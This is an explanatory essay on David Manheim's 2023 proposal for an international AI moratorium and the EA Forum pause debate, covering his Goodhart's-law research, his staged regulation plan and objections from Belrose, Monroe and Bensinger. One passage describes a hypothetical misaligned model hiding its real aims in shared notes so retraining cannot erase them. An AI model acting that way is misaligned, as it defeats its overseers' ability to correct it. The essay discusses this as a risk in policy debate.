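# David Manheim's 2023 case for an AI moratorium

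## Who is David Manheim, and what did he say about AI risk before September 2023?

David Manheim is a forecaster and policy researcher who works on catastrophic risks, mainly from biology and artificial intelligence. He founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), a non-profit in Israel. In September 2023 he wrote one of the opening essays in a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether AI developers should stop training more powerful models. The forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Many of them work on AI risk, and a central fear among them is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend.

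In that debate, a pause is a temporary halt to training models above some level of capability or size. Manheim uses "moratorium" to mean an international ban on dangerous kinds of model. States would negotiate the ban, it would have no fixed end, and regulators could relax it as evidence of safety came in. In *What's in a Pause?*, his essay for the debate, Manheim (2023) called for a moratorium and said he could support none of the concrete pause proposals then on offer. His earlier writing helps to show where that position came from, though it discusses halting AI less than his later reputation might suggest.

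### Forecasting, ALTER and arms control

The Foresight Institute's profile *David Manheim* describes him as one of the original superforecasters of the Good Judgment Project, which used that name for its most accurate forecasters. The project won a forecasting competition run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Questions in such tournaments have clear answers within a fairly short time, and Manheim has been wary of applying the same confidence to AI. In an undated comment on the EA Forum, he wrote that models of AI timelines are so uncertain that the difference between a 25% and a 75% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a decade is no more than a rounding error. AGI usually means a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. If forecasts are that uncertain, there is little reason to delay policy until they improve.

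On the funding site Manifund, Manheim says he is founder and head of research and policy at ALTER, a visiting lecturer at the Technion, and an adviser to several organisations. The page for the Technion's *AI Safety Israel Conference* lists Dr. Manheim on the organising committee. A grants table on the Longterm Wiki, *Three months of setup costs for a new organization*, records a $30,000 grant in 2019 for work on companies and states that matter to existential risk (risk to humanity's survival or long-term future). In October 2021 he received $80,000 to study the structure of risks from AI and $5,000 towards setting up an organisation in Israel.

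That organisation became ALTER. According to the EA Forum's entry *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience*, its largest funder was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave $423,000. The Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave $320,000, and ALTER returned most of it.

AI governance was a small part of what ALTER did. In its mid-2023 update, ALTER reported an AI safety conference at the Technion with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and support for a mathematical research programme led by Vanessa Kosoy. It also reported a campaign to have Israel iodise its salt, because ALTER estimated that iodine deficiency costs the median child born there four IQ points. On AI policy the update mentions only that Manheim had worked on "a number of small projects", largely with other groups. The biosecurity work is more telling for what came later. Manheim and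 a colleague, Rona Tobolsky, attended the Ninth Review Conference of the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that Israel has not joined, and looked for ways to draw Israel in. So when he came to write about a negotiated ban on dangerous AI, he had watched states argue over a ban on something else. (He moved further in this direction afterwards: in *ALTER Israel* (2024), Manheim announced that he would consult for the RAND Corporation, mostly on biological risk and its overlap with AI.)

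### How measures fail

In his technical writing, Manheim often discusses Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. For example, a school that rewards test scores may raise them without improving education. In 2018 Manheim and the mathematician Scott Garrabrant sorted the ways this happens into four categories. Manheim had pushed to turn Garrabrant's original blog post into a paper.

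*Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of AI agents, explains the regressional type with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height correlates with skill imperfectly, so the tallest candidates are on average less exceptional as players than as tall people. The arithmetic is simple. Let the measure be $M = G + \varepsilon$, where $G$ is the thing wanted and $\varepsilon$ is independent noise, both normally distributed around zero. Then the expected value of $G$ for a candidate who scores $m$ is

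$$E[G \mid M = m] = m \cdot \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}.$$

If the noise varies as much as the goal does, half of any outstanding score is luck. Anyone who knows both variances can correct for this, so *Embedded Agency* treats the regressional type as the easiest to overcome.

In the extremal type, which is worse, strong selection pushes a system out of the range in which the correlation held, and the system's behaviour can change sharply with little warning. In the causal type, the measure and the goal move together without one causing the other, so changing the measure does not advance the goal. Thick-soled shoes, for example, make a team measure taller but do not improve its play. In the adversarial type, somebody games the measure on purpose. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), which applies the scheme to real cases, notes that Manheim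 and Garrabrant subdivided this type by the behaviour of two parties, a regulator who sets the measure and an agent who responds to it.

The scheme has fairly direct implications for AI regulation, though they go beyond what the paper says. Regulators cannot observe danger itself, so they use stand-ins such as a test score or a model's compute, the computing power used to train or run it. A developer can stay under a compute limit and still build something dangerous with better algorithms. A model can pass every test in the range where testers have experience and behave differently beyond it. The same difficulty applies to Manheim's own 2023 proposal, which set its limit at the size of GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time.

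He did not think more careful measurement would easily avoid this problem. In remarks collected in *All of Davidmanheim's Comments + Replies* on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical AI safety, he rejected a comparison between measuring alignment and measuring weight or temperature. He argued that physicists can measure temperature because they understand the laws that govern it, while nobody has a comparable understanding of human values. Elsewhere on the same page, he said that using several measures at once makes gaming harder but has drawbacks.

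Manheim's *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) extended the analysis to multiple AI systems that interact. Each system relies on a simplified model of a world that includes the other systems. The others can run into gaps in its model by accident, or find and exploit them. A regulator that approves AI systems one at a time could therefore miss failures that appear only when the systems interact.

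He also took part in a project on Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR), an attempt to map how the disputed assumptions about AI risk depend on one another. In Alignment Forum comments, he argued that how hard it is to align an AI system and how long people have to do it are separate questions, even though the chance of success depends on both. He thought slower governance approaches could still work if AI capabilities eventually made a sudden jump, provided the jump was far enough away. Samuel Dylan Martin replied that the two questions are correlated in practice, because people who expect a sudden jump tend to think alignment is hard for the same reason. Martin's point is fair, but Manheim's distinction leaves open the possibility that governments might respond to a hard alignment problem by lengthening the time available, which the gloomier accounts of the time tended to overlook.

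### The idea of slowing down

For years, few people who worried about AI risk had openly pursued slowing AI development. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, set out to change this in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She complained that people in her field would spend a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet dismiss as hopeless the idea of asking people not to build a dangerous one. She counted three things as slowing down: making AI progress slower in general, shifting effort towards less risky work, and halting certain kinds of work until there was strong confidence that they were safe. The last is close to what Manheim would later mean by a moratorium.

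Grace responded to a list of objections, several from the writer Scott Alexander. They included that careful developers would slow down while reckless ones won the race, that worldwide coordination looked close to impossible, and that campaigning for delay would antagonise the AI researchers whose goodwill the safety community needed. Her main reply was that restraint is ordinary. Societies have held back nuclear power, human cloning, geoengineering and much medical research despite their economic value. Grace also argued that coordination often works through stigma or shared understanding, without a world government.

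A commenter under the EA Forum copy of *Let's think about slowing down AI* quoted two counterarguments from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. The first was that a delay could create an overhang of unused potential, such as better chips and algorithms, which could make progress jump when the delay ended. The second was that restrictions would probably bind the companies that cared about safety more than those that did not. Manheim is not among the commenters there or the many people Grace thanks for discussion. This is only weak evidence about his view, since people also discussed the essay on LessWrong and in an earlier Forum thread.

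The idea reached the newspapers three months later, in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risks, published an open letter. Stein-Perlman (2023) reposted it to the EA Forum as *FLI open letter*. The institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key actors, and governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. Work on making existing systems safer and more accurate could continue. The institute also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm that AI causes.

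About 30,000 people signed, including Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Forum readers were divided. Some asked why the pause should last six months and why it should start now, and one pointed out that the letter never specified what danger a model stronger than GPT-4 would pose. Others thought the details hardly mattered, because the letter was useful for making a previously unspeakable request sound normal. It is unclear whether Manheim signed. He is not among the handful of signatories named in the Forum post, and he did not join the discussion under Stein-Perlman's post.

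### Summer 2023

Manheim wrote more about AI that summer. On 26 June 2023 he published an EA Forum post titled *"Safety Culture for AI" is important, but isn't going to be easy*, which linked to a paper. Safety culture is a term from industries such as nuclear power, where it means the shared habits that lead staff to put safety ahead of output. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, probably from before that July, Manheim wrote that academic researchers try things to see what happens, which is fine for discovery but insufficient for safety. Fields whose experiments can hurt people therefore have some oversight that imposes safety requirements, he wrote, but machine learning "does not, yet". If good habits will be slow to form inside AI companies, that is a reason to impose rules from outside.

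In a short EA Forum comment, apparently from before 9 July, Manheim called himself a fan of joint and several liability for language models, which lets a victim recover the whole loss from any one of the responsible parties. He wanted it to cover anyone who had not explicitly stopped a harmful use, which would give every company involved a reason to police the others.

Manheim's fullest statement from these months is his essay of 6 July, *A Defense of Work on Mathematical AI Safety* (Manheim, 2023). In it he answered the claim that foundational research had become pointless because dangerous AI would arrive too soon. He wrote that this claim assumes policy and governance will fail. Even if AGI came soon, he argued, some mix of regulation, limited deployment and human oversight might keep it in check, optimistically for a decade or two. But he did not expect such measures to hold against systems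 far more capable than people, so the slow mathematical work still mattered. His argument depends both on governance providing more time and on researchers using it.

A reader, Marcel D, then asked whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, might soon speed up the mathematical work. In his earliest known statement on a halt, Manheim replied on 10 July, "I would prefer a pause on LLMs that are more capable". He wanted a pause partly to allow time to work out how to align such models. He added that models able to do useful safety research would help at least as much with making AI more powerful, so he considered them a net loss.

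This sentence is limited evidence of Manheim's position because it comes from a comment thread and gives no length, threshold or means of enforcement for a pause. But it plainly supports one, and no statement by him against a pause from before September 2023 has come to light. The available evidence therefore doesn't show that he changed from opponent to supporter.

In his last Forum post before the debate, on 1 August, Manheim asked what autonomy is and how it leads to greater risk from AI. His undated comment on the Alignment Forum suggests one way this could happen. He imagined systems built like AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model pursue a task through many steps without a person directing each one. Copies of the model would share written notes, and a misaligned model might keep its real aims there, where retraining would not erase them. Matthew Gray objected that retraining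 would still change how the model reads its own notes. Either way, the risk in this scenario depends on what people connect a model to and let it do unsupervised, which a limit on model size alone would not address.

### The Forum debate

By September, people had argued about pausing AI for half a year with little agreement on what a pause would be. Ben West organised a debate week on the EA Forum, loosely modelled on Cato Unbound, an online journal in which invited writers answer one another's essays. The week was to open with three posts on 16 September, followed by one a day, each from a different author. Many of the participants would comment on each other's work, and Scott Alexander would write the conclusion. West thought consensus was unlikely but hoped the debate would clarify the policy options.

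Eleven people agreed to take part, as individuals and not for their employers:

| Participant | Affiliation or role |
|---|---|
| David Manheim | ALTER |
| Matthew Barnett | Epoch AI |
| Zach Stein-Perlman | AI Impacts |
| Holly Elmore | AI pause advocate |
| Buck Shlegeris | Redwood Research |
| Rob Bensinger | Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| Nora Belrose | EleutherAI |
| Thomas Larsen | Center for AI Policy |
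| Quintin Pope | Oregon State University |
| Anonymous researcher | A major AI lab |
| Anonymous professor | University not given |

Readers began arguing before the first essay appeared. One warned that people used "overhang" in several senses, and that "pause", when undefined, most often meant a government ban on training runs above some amount of compute. Another asked whether a pause really differed from the supposedly moderate alternative of testing models for dangerous capabilities. If a test came back positive, somebody would have to stop, so this reader thought the choice was mostly about timing. Testing models this way amounts to a conditional pause, which begins only once models show specified dangerous abilities. Its defenders answered that each round of tests would produce evidence, which might persuade legislators whom an abstract warning would not.

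For the opening posts, West assigned Belrose to set out the risks of a pause and Larsen to offer a concrete policy proposal. Manheim was to explain what a pause would include and how it would work, and to suggest possible steps towards one.

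## What did Manheim propose in the September 2023 pause debate?

Manheim posted *What's in a Pause?* on 16 September 2023, the first day of the debate. He thought it meant little to agree or disagree with a policy that had no details, so he set out to supply some. He treated the question of how dangerous AI is as a separate discussion. People would have to decide what to do while still disagreeing about the risk, and he asked the other participants to take that disagreement as given.

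### What he ruled out

Manheim first rejected an immediate, temporary pause because nobody could monitor it, let alone enforce it, even if most parties agreed to stop. He noted that governments had no way to track who was building or deploying AI systems. A company that broke its promise could therefore expect to get away with it.

If a single company or country announced a halt, others would have no good reason to believe it without some form of assurance. Even an honest halt would do little about the race between developers, and it would favour the least responsible of them. For example, if three companies are level and the most careful one stops for a year, the two less careful companies will be ahead at the end of it. Manheim concluded that the kind of moratorium worth discussing was an agreement among many countries and the international corporations that build the models.

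He also wrote that he did not think there was "a concrete proposal to temporarily or permanently pause that I could support". The proposals of the time lacked clear criteria for what to stop, support from the governments and companies that would have to carry them out, and a reasonable way to check compliance. These faults are fixable in principle, so his statement doesn't commit him to opposing a pause as such.

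Manheim was slightly less critical of the voluntary six-month pause requested in the March 2023 open letter. He thought companies could do it and that it might be a valuable signal, but he suspected they would use it as a smokescreen, continuing all their work and releasing their models slightly later. He also argued that governments did not need such a pause to start building institutions, and that six months would do little about the risks from advanced AI. He therefore called it more of a distraction than a serious proposal, though he granted that it had started to move the Overton window, the range of policies that people are willing to discuss seriously.

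### What the moratorium would cover

Manheim said that a moratorium would leave existing systems in place. Academics could go on studying current models, and safety research could continue as long as it did not involve building dangerous systems. That condition matters because safety researchers can't study a stronger model until somebody builds it. Developers could also go ahead with any system they had reasonably shown to be low-risk, though Manheim admitted that it was unclear how they would show this.

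Manheim believed that most critics of a moratorium already accepted its basic premise, that nobody should build dangerous systems, and disagreed only about where to draw the line. As examples he gave Ilya Sutskever and Sam Altman of OpenAI, the rival developer Anthropic, and the AI researchers Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun. His one exception was the investor Marc Andreessen, who opposed any restrictions and wanted to fight misuse of AI with more AI. This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because a researcher who expects no system to be dangerous for decades can accept the premise without giving anything up.

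Manheim thought negotiations should settle where to draw the line, including whether to let people connect models to arbitrary plugins, whether to ban developers from releasing models openly, and when development has to stop. All of these issues worried him, but he declined to dictate answers because a treaty would need the consent of states that saw the risks differently.

Manheim named some cases that he thought should clearly be banned. A self-driving system that targets pedestrians would already be illegal to use, and he wanted it to be illegal to build as well. He took a similar view of models for developing chemical or biological weapons. He also included any model that might turn out to be a "black ball", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. A black ball is much harder to identify than a system with a criminal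 purpose, because regulators would have to recognise it before anyone had seen what it does.

To sort the cases in between, Manheim wanted standards that would put future models into three classes:

| Class | What a developer may do |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Nothing: the model is banned |
| High risk | Proceed only with approval |
| Low risk | Deploy freely |

Manheim took the idea from the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, which sorts applications of AI in a similar way. Models are harder to sort than applications, because an application such as a CV-screening tool has a known purpose, whereas people can put a general model to thousands of uses its developer never considered. Manheim accepted that it was not obvious which models posed unacceptable risks. He thought this called for caution, particularly about larger models, whose abilities can grow unpredictably and which "may be dangerous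 by default". His later use of size as a legal threshold depends on this link between size and unpredictability.

Manheim wanted a governing body that could make and revise decisions, because a fixed list of banned models would soon be out of date. He thought states should start building it at once and agree in advance that it would restrict dangerous developments. Each ban on a type of dangerous model would have no end date. AI safety experts would take part in the body's work, and as they came to agree that certain kinds of system were safe, it would relax the rules for those systems. For example, it might keep a ban on autonomous research agents for decades but lift one on medical models after two years.

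Unlike a six-month pause, this restriction would end on the basis of evidence rather than on a set date. The proposal also fits Manheim's years of research on how people game fixed measures, since a body that can change its criteria is harder to game than a number in a statute. But Manheim did not say what evidence would be enough or how many experts would have to agree. He left those details to specialists in global governance and was fairly confident that they would work them out.

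### Why act before people agree

Manheim conceded that regulation has downsides: governments can act too soon, allow too little, or ban work that would have brought great benefits. He argued that leaving development unrestricted is also a choice with downsides, so people who want to move slowly on regulation have to justify their position as much as people who want a ban.

He explained the urgency by comparing AI to a fire in a building. If there was ever going to be a fire alarm for AI, he wrote, at least one had been ringing for months. He said the AI of 2023 posed no immediate threat to humanity's existence, just as a fire in the basement is not yet burning the people in the attic. But it was already hurting some people and would do more damage if everyone ignored it. He compared voluntary promises by AI companies to turning on the sink, which is no answer for those who agree that there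 is a fire. Those who do not yet agree, he argued, would presumably still want a sprinkler system.

Manheim used "sprinkler system" to mean institutions that are at least capable of banning AI systems. A building's owner installs sprinklers before there is a fire, because nobody can install them during one. If governments need four years to build a working regulator, and the evidence convinces everybody only two years before a dangerous model appears, then waiting for agreement leaves the world without a regulator for the first two years after the model appears. Someone who thinks the risk is small but not zero can accept this argument if the institutions are cheap.

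The comparison is weaker on that last condition. Sprinklers do almost nothing until there is a fire, but officials with the power to ban models might ban harmless ones, a drawback Manheim himself had listed. His argument is strongest for measures that only gather information or prepare legal powers, which make up most of what he asked governments to do immediately.

### Steps for national governments

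Manheim wanted at least the major countries, and ideally every country, to build the capacity to monitor AI use and enforce rules. He also wanted them to clarify which legal powers they had to restrict models that break existing laws, and to set a timetable for an international moratorium.

Monitoring would apply to every group that develops, deploys or uses models larger than GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Developers would register the training of such a model and its intended applications, either publicly or with a government agency. They would describe the training data and their methods for reducing bias, monitoring use and preventing misuse. They would also state in advance what they expected the model to be able to do. This last requirement is useful because a company whose models repeatedly turn out more capable than it predicted does not understand what it is building.

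In addition to a size threshold, Manheim proposed that governments monitor models in fields where misuse is especially likely, and set specific rules on human oversight for systems built for autonomous reasoning, such as AutoGPT. A size threshold alone would miss some dangerous models, since a small specialised model can help to design a toxic chemical. Manheim thought governments already had the legal authority to impose such requirements. Consumer protection law gives the state a reason to ask about any model that a company sells to consumers or uses to make decisions that affect customers.

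On enforcement, Manheim mainly argued that AI does not excuse conduct that is already illegal. He gave the examples of stock market manipulation, incitement to violence and election interference, all of which existing models could assist. He wanted governments to prosecute such misuse and settle who is responsible for it among the model's developer, the company that builds an application on the model, and the user. He also argued that trying to enforce these laws would reveal how little capacity governments had to investigate misuse, which he considered unacceptable with larger risks approaching.

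Weapons were a special case, because treaties already impose duties on states. Manheim interpreted the Biological Weapons Convention to mean that a country violates it by allowing anyone to develop bioweapons, even if the state has no part in it. He thought the Chemical Weapons Convention was less broad and did not directly ban the use of AI to develop chemical weapons. He wrote that governments could not yet monitor or prevent the use of AI to develop either kind of weapon.

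Manheim suggested joint and several liability for misuse, copyright violation and illegal discrimination until clearer rules existed. He had already favoured this approach for language models. Suppose a bank uses a lending application that a software firm built on another company's model, and it illegally turns down an applicant, who loses $100,000. The applicant could claim the full sum from the bank, the software firm or the model's developer, without proving how much each was at fault. Manheim expected this to motivate companies to help write clear rules on what each must do to avoid liability. He called the measure a "band-aid", and it would do little about a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for.

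### The 2025 ban

Manheim worried that even a government that took all these steps might never address the largest risks. Politicians would argue about job losses, taxation and intellectual property, which he accepted AI policy would have to deal with. But a country could solve all of these problems and remain exposed to systems more capable than people. He wanted a legal provision to keep the larger risks on the agenda.

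Manheim called on every country to immediately pass a law that, starting in 2025, would ban training or deploying any AI system larger than GPT-4 unless an international regulator with the authority to reject applications had reviewed it. He acknowledged that this would not help with the most obvious immediate harms, and gave that as the reason it was needed. He thought governments could announce many of his measures quickly, perhaps at the AI summit the UK was about to host, though they did not seem to be on track to do so.

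A hypothetical case shows how the law would work: every country has passed it, and a company wants to train a model larger than GPT-4 early in 2025 and release it later that year.

Suppose first that the international regulator exists. The company registers its plans with its own government, since the model is well above the GPT-3 threshold. It must then apply to the regulator before training, because the ban covers training as well as deployment. There is no model to test yet, so the reviewers have to rely on the company's own forecast and on experience with smaller models. If they judge the risk unacceptable, the company may not train the model. If they judge it high, the company needs their approval, and if low, it may go ahead. After training, the reviewers could compare the model's abilities with the forecast, and a large gap would be a good reason to review the model again before release.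 Manheim does not say whether there would be a second review.

If states failed to set up the regulator, the company would still register its plans, but nobody could review its model. Because the law bans every unreviewed model above the threshold, the model would be banned however harmless it was or however good the company's evidence, and no official would have to find it dangerous. The law would therefore pause all models larger than GPT-4 by default until states created a regulator. Manheim does not spell out this result, but it follows from his wording, which has the ban apply "pending international governance regimes".

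If governments do nothing after a six-month pause, development resumes in the seventh month, whereas Manheim's law, once passed, would keep the ban in place until they acted. Companies that wanted to build larger models would therefore have a reason to lobby for an international regulator, much as joint and several liability would give them a reason to lobby for clear rules.

The proposal is harder to apply to models finished before the deadline. If a company trained and released a model larger than GPT-4 in 2024, it would have broken no law at the time. Read literally, though, the ban on deployment would require the company to take the model off the market in 2025 unless the regulator had reviewed it. Manheim had promised that nobody would withdraw current systems, but he wrote that in September 2023, when GPT-4 was the strongest model.

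### How this fits with his refusal to back a pause

Manheim supported no pause proposal, but he suggested a law that might well produce a pause. These positions are compatible mostly because the law would not take effect until 2025. He had objected that there were no criteria for a pause, no support from the necessary parties and no means of monitoring. The delay would give governments at least fifteen months to work on monitoring and to negotiate, and in the meantime anyone could legally train a model larger than GPT-4. The law would also provide a criterion, and a country that passed it would be showing its support.

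The proposal fits less well with his objection to unilateral halts. He asked every country to pass the law, but he did not make any country's ban conditional on what the others did. If only a few countries passed it and no regulator appeared, their companies would have to stop while companies elsewhere carried on. A statute is more credible than a company's announcement, which partly answers his objection, but it would still give an advantage to developers in countries that had not passed one.

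Manheim described the plan somewhat inconsistently during the debate. In the comments under Nora Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), he listed steps he wanted in place now and wrote that "none of them are a pause". The steps were monitoring compute, enforcing existing law, and committing to build an international regime, and he left out the 2025 ban. Yet in the same exchange he said that he was calling for action to "regulate and stop larger and more dangerous models immediately". The most likely reading is that he wanted governments to act immediately and the halt on larger models to follow in 2025.

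### What counts as "larger"?

Both of Manheim's thresholds depend on comparing models by size, but he never defines size. "Larger than GPT-4" could refer to the number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training, or to the compute used in training. One commenter under Belrose's essay put GPT-4's training at about $2 \times 10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A model trained with five times as many operations but half of GPT-4's parameters would be larger by compute and smaller by parameter count. Belrose predicted that developers under a pause would exploit this kind of loophole by building models that had fewer parameters than GPT-4 but used them more efficiently.

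On 19 September Lukas Gloor, a Forum commenter who strongly agreed with the 2025 ban, pointed out that Manheim had said little about limits on compute. Gloor thought compute was good to regulate because officials can count it and restrict access to it, and two developers cannot use the same chips at once. He suggested a cap that would change over time, since a fixed one becomes easier to evade as computing gets cheaper. Manheim replied that these were good points for technical discussions of implementation, but he did not think it made sense to focus on them while the question was whether to regulate AI or have a moratorium at all.

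That answer is reasonable for most of his plan, in which an international body would work out the criteria and revise them as the technology changed. It works less well for the 2025 ban. If that body did not exist by then, national authorities would have to define "larger" themselves, and a developer could move its training to the country with the most lenient definition.

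## What did others in effective altruism object, and how did he answer?

Nora Belrose thought Manheim's plan would either fail or do harm, while Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted something stronger and sooner. Manheim answered both in comment threads and then wrote a second essay, *How could a moratorium fail?*, which the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* page dates to 22 September. *Pause For Thought* (2023), Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, quotes the passage where Manheim said which objections had swayed him.

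### If only some countries pause

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose distinguished the pause advocates might want from the one governments would probably adopt. Every government that might develop powerful AI would need to sign on to an ideal pause. She thought this very unlikely, because each country could gain wealth and military power by refusing to sign or by cheating. She therefore considered a pause in only one or more Western countries. In that case, she argued, the least cautious researchers would work for laboratories elsewhere, perhaps remotely, and illegal laboratories would rent computing power abroad. Governments outside the pause would try to catch up, and as they did, pressure to lift it quickly would grow.

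Manheim called this "a giant straw man". He said he was proposing stop-gap rules to make stronger international regulation possible, and he complained that Belrose had had the other two opening essays for a week. Belrose replied that calling a pause a stop-gap doesn't guarantee that a global agreement will follow. She asked whether a pause without such an agreement would leave the world worse off than no pause at all.

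The charge is fair for the international moratorium, because Manheim wanted states to negotiate it first. It is less fair for his proposed 2025 law, which could leave a few countries in the situation Belrose described.

Manheim gave a better answer on 20 September, when he argued that it matters how such efforts fail. He described the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as mostly effective. The Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war, was ineffective but in his view still led to a huge change. He could think of few treaties that had backfired, though he granted that a treaty might get in the way of a stronger one later. This is a reasonable defence of negotiating, but his examples are all treaties, and Belrose was asking about national bans without a treaty. Her question therefore remains open for the 2025 law.

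### Treaty precedents

Gerald Monroe, a Forum commenter, pressed Manheim harder on whether states would ever agree. He pointed out that the leaders of the US, China, Russia and Israel had all called AI a technology their countries must have. Manheim replied that many leaders had also called it an existential risk, and cited the NPT along with SALT and START, which limited American and Soviet nuclear arsenals. Monroe answered that the great powers had built enormous arsenals before they agreed to limit them. He offered to bet up to $1,000 that nobody could name a very powerful and useful technology that the world had effectively banned in the past 150 years.

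Manheim cited the worldwide ban on CFCs, the ozone-destroying chemicals once used in a huge range of products, and the ban on human cloning through a UN declaration. He admitted that neither was exactly what Monroe had in mind.

Both precedents are weaker than Manheim needs. Manufacturers could replace CFCs with something more expensive that did the same job, whereas smaller models are only a partial substitute for larger ones. The UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning is not binding, so the actual bans come from national laws, and cloning never had AI's profit potential. Belrose similarly dismissed the chemical weapons ban as a precedent because she expected advanced AI to be far more useful than any chemical weapon.

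Manheim replied that he was asking for less than a full ban, because his moratorium would allow systems that developers had shown to be safe. He added that AI is useful only if it is safe, and that otherwise it is "a complex form of Russian roulette on a civilizational scale". That argument should persuade a government that already believes in the danger, but it gives other governments little reason to stop.

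In his second essay, Manheim said Monroe had convinced him that a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had argued from the nuclear analogy. He still rejected Monroe's claim that it would take a series of extremely improbable events, because he thought countries would be motivated to preserve the status quo. Their views on monitoring were closer. Monroe wanted officials to know where every large cluster of AI chips was, who was paying for it and which model it was running, and he thought they could find hidden clusters by their heat or power use. Manheim wanted much the same information, but also wanted regulators to be able to use it to stop a project.

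### Belrose's numbers on tyranny

Belrose also opposed a global pause even if it worked. She thought enforcing one would require a global government, which would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, an outcome she considered an existential catastrophe. Manheim replied that people had said the same about plans to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and that the world had mostly contained them without a global dictatorship.

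On 21 September Belrose put the existential risk from a technical failure of alignment at 1–2%. She put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30–40% if efforts to enforce a global pause succeeded.

To compare these, suppose that the two outcomes are equally bad and leave out every other cost and benefit. Let $r$ be the risk of a misalignment catastrophe without a pause, $s$ the share of that risk that an enforced pause removes, and $q$ the chance of tyranny that it creates. The pause lowers the total risk if

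$$r \cdot s > q.$$

Even if a pause removed all the misalignment risk ($s = 1$), that risk would have to be above 30–40% to justify the pause. On Belrose's figures, the pause would replace one risk with another 15 to 40 times as large. Her doubt that efforts to secure a pause would succeed matters only if failed efforts also do harm, as she believed they would. Otherwise, it reduces the pause's expected benefit and expected harm equally.

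Manheim objected that "the efforts" could mean very different things. One possibility was a new world body with military powers that monitored and stopped the production of GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. Another was a standard treaty under which several parties carry out inspections. If $w$ is the chance that a successful pause needs the world body, then

$$q = w \cdot q_{\text{body}} + (1 - w) \cdot q_{\text{treaty}}.$$

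Neither of them gave separate figures for the two cases. The table below uses made-up values of 40% for the world body and 1% for the inspection treaty.

| Chance that a world body is necessary | Overall chance of tyranny | Break-even misalignment risk if the pause removes all of it | Break-even if the pause removes half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| 90% | 36% | 36% | 72% |
| 50% | 20.5% | 20.5% | 41% |
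| 10% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| 0% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

The 90% row is close to the middle of Belrose's range. If an inspection treaty would certainly be enough, the break-even point falls to 1–2%, which is her estimate of the misalignment risk, so Manheim's distinction could remove most of her objection. But even a 10% chance of needing the world body would raise the break-even point to about 5%, and she would still oppose the pause. Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at around 20%. If the pause removed all of that risk, he would be almost exactly at break-even in the 50% row.

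In her last reply, on 24 September, Belrose gave some probability to the standard treaty but thought global governance would very likely be necessary. Alexander reported that she thought a successful treaty would have to involve some level of global tyranny, which is a stronger claim than the one she made. He thought the worry was silly anyway, because when global treaties fail, it is usually because nobody signs them or they don't work.

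The exchange therefore ended on a factual disagreement about enforcement. Manheim seems to have recognized this, since he wrote in his second essay that Belrose had convinced him people in the debate differed mostly in their predictions and much less in their values. Others have since worked on the details of enforcement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full example agreement, along with ways to locate existing AI chips and bring them under monitoring. Such a draft can make inspection more concrete, but how other states would respond if one of them cheated remains uncertain.

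### Overhang

Belrose's argument about hardware applies to any pause that ends. She noted that the computing power a dollar buys in GPUs had doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. If governments lifted a pause all at once, developers could use the whole improvement immediately, and AI might become much more capable before anyone had time to find and correct its faults.

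Manheim agreed that a sudden jump was more likely if governments stopped development temporarily and then removed all limits, but he said nobody was advocating this. In a comment to Bensinger, he added that algorithmic advances could accumulate too. During a pause of known length, companies could work on separate advances, build data centres and prepare data, then use everything for one large model when the pause ended. Under open-ended regulation, they would have less reason to prepare, because the regulator might reject the model they were preparing for.

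A gradual exit would reduce the jump but wouldn't remove the problem. Suppose, for illustration, that hardware becomes four times as good during a five-year ban. Lifting the ban in a day would produce a fourfold jump. If the regulator instead raised the limit steadily over the next five years until developers had caught up, the computing power they could use per dollar would grow by 74% a year, instead of the normal 32%. Belrose made this point in general terms and also doubted that politicians would manage a careful exit. Manheim's plan to relax the rules for one kind of system at a time is at least gradual, but it has no schedule, so the size of the remaining overhang is hard to estimate.

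### Would a voluntary halt help?

Bensinger agreed with much of Manheim's essay, including the need for an international agreement, but thought Manheim was too dismissive of voluntary action. He pointed out that scientists had restricted their own research before without widespread deception, as biologists did at the Asilomar conference in 1975. If DeepMind gave a concrete, detailed account of suspending its most advanced work, Bensinger thought he could easily be 75% confident that it was true, though 95% would be hard to reach. He added that if the current leaders in AI all stopped, this could give the world years to arrange an enforced global pause.

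If three leading companies made such a promise and his 75% applied independently to each, the chance that all three would stop would be only 42%. That might satisfy an observer who would welcome any delay, but a company deciding whether to give up its own lead would probably want better odds.

Manheim had also warned that a unilateral halt helps the least responsible developers. Bensinger thought this hardly mattered, because he did not expect even the most careful company to be able to use smarter-than-human AI safely.

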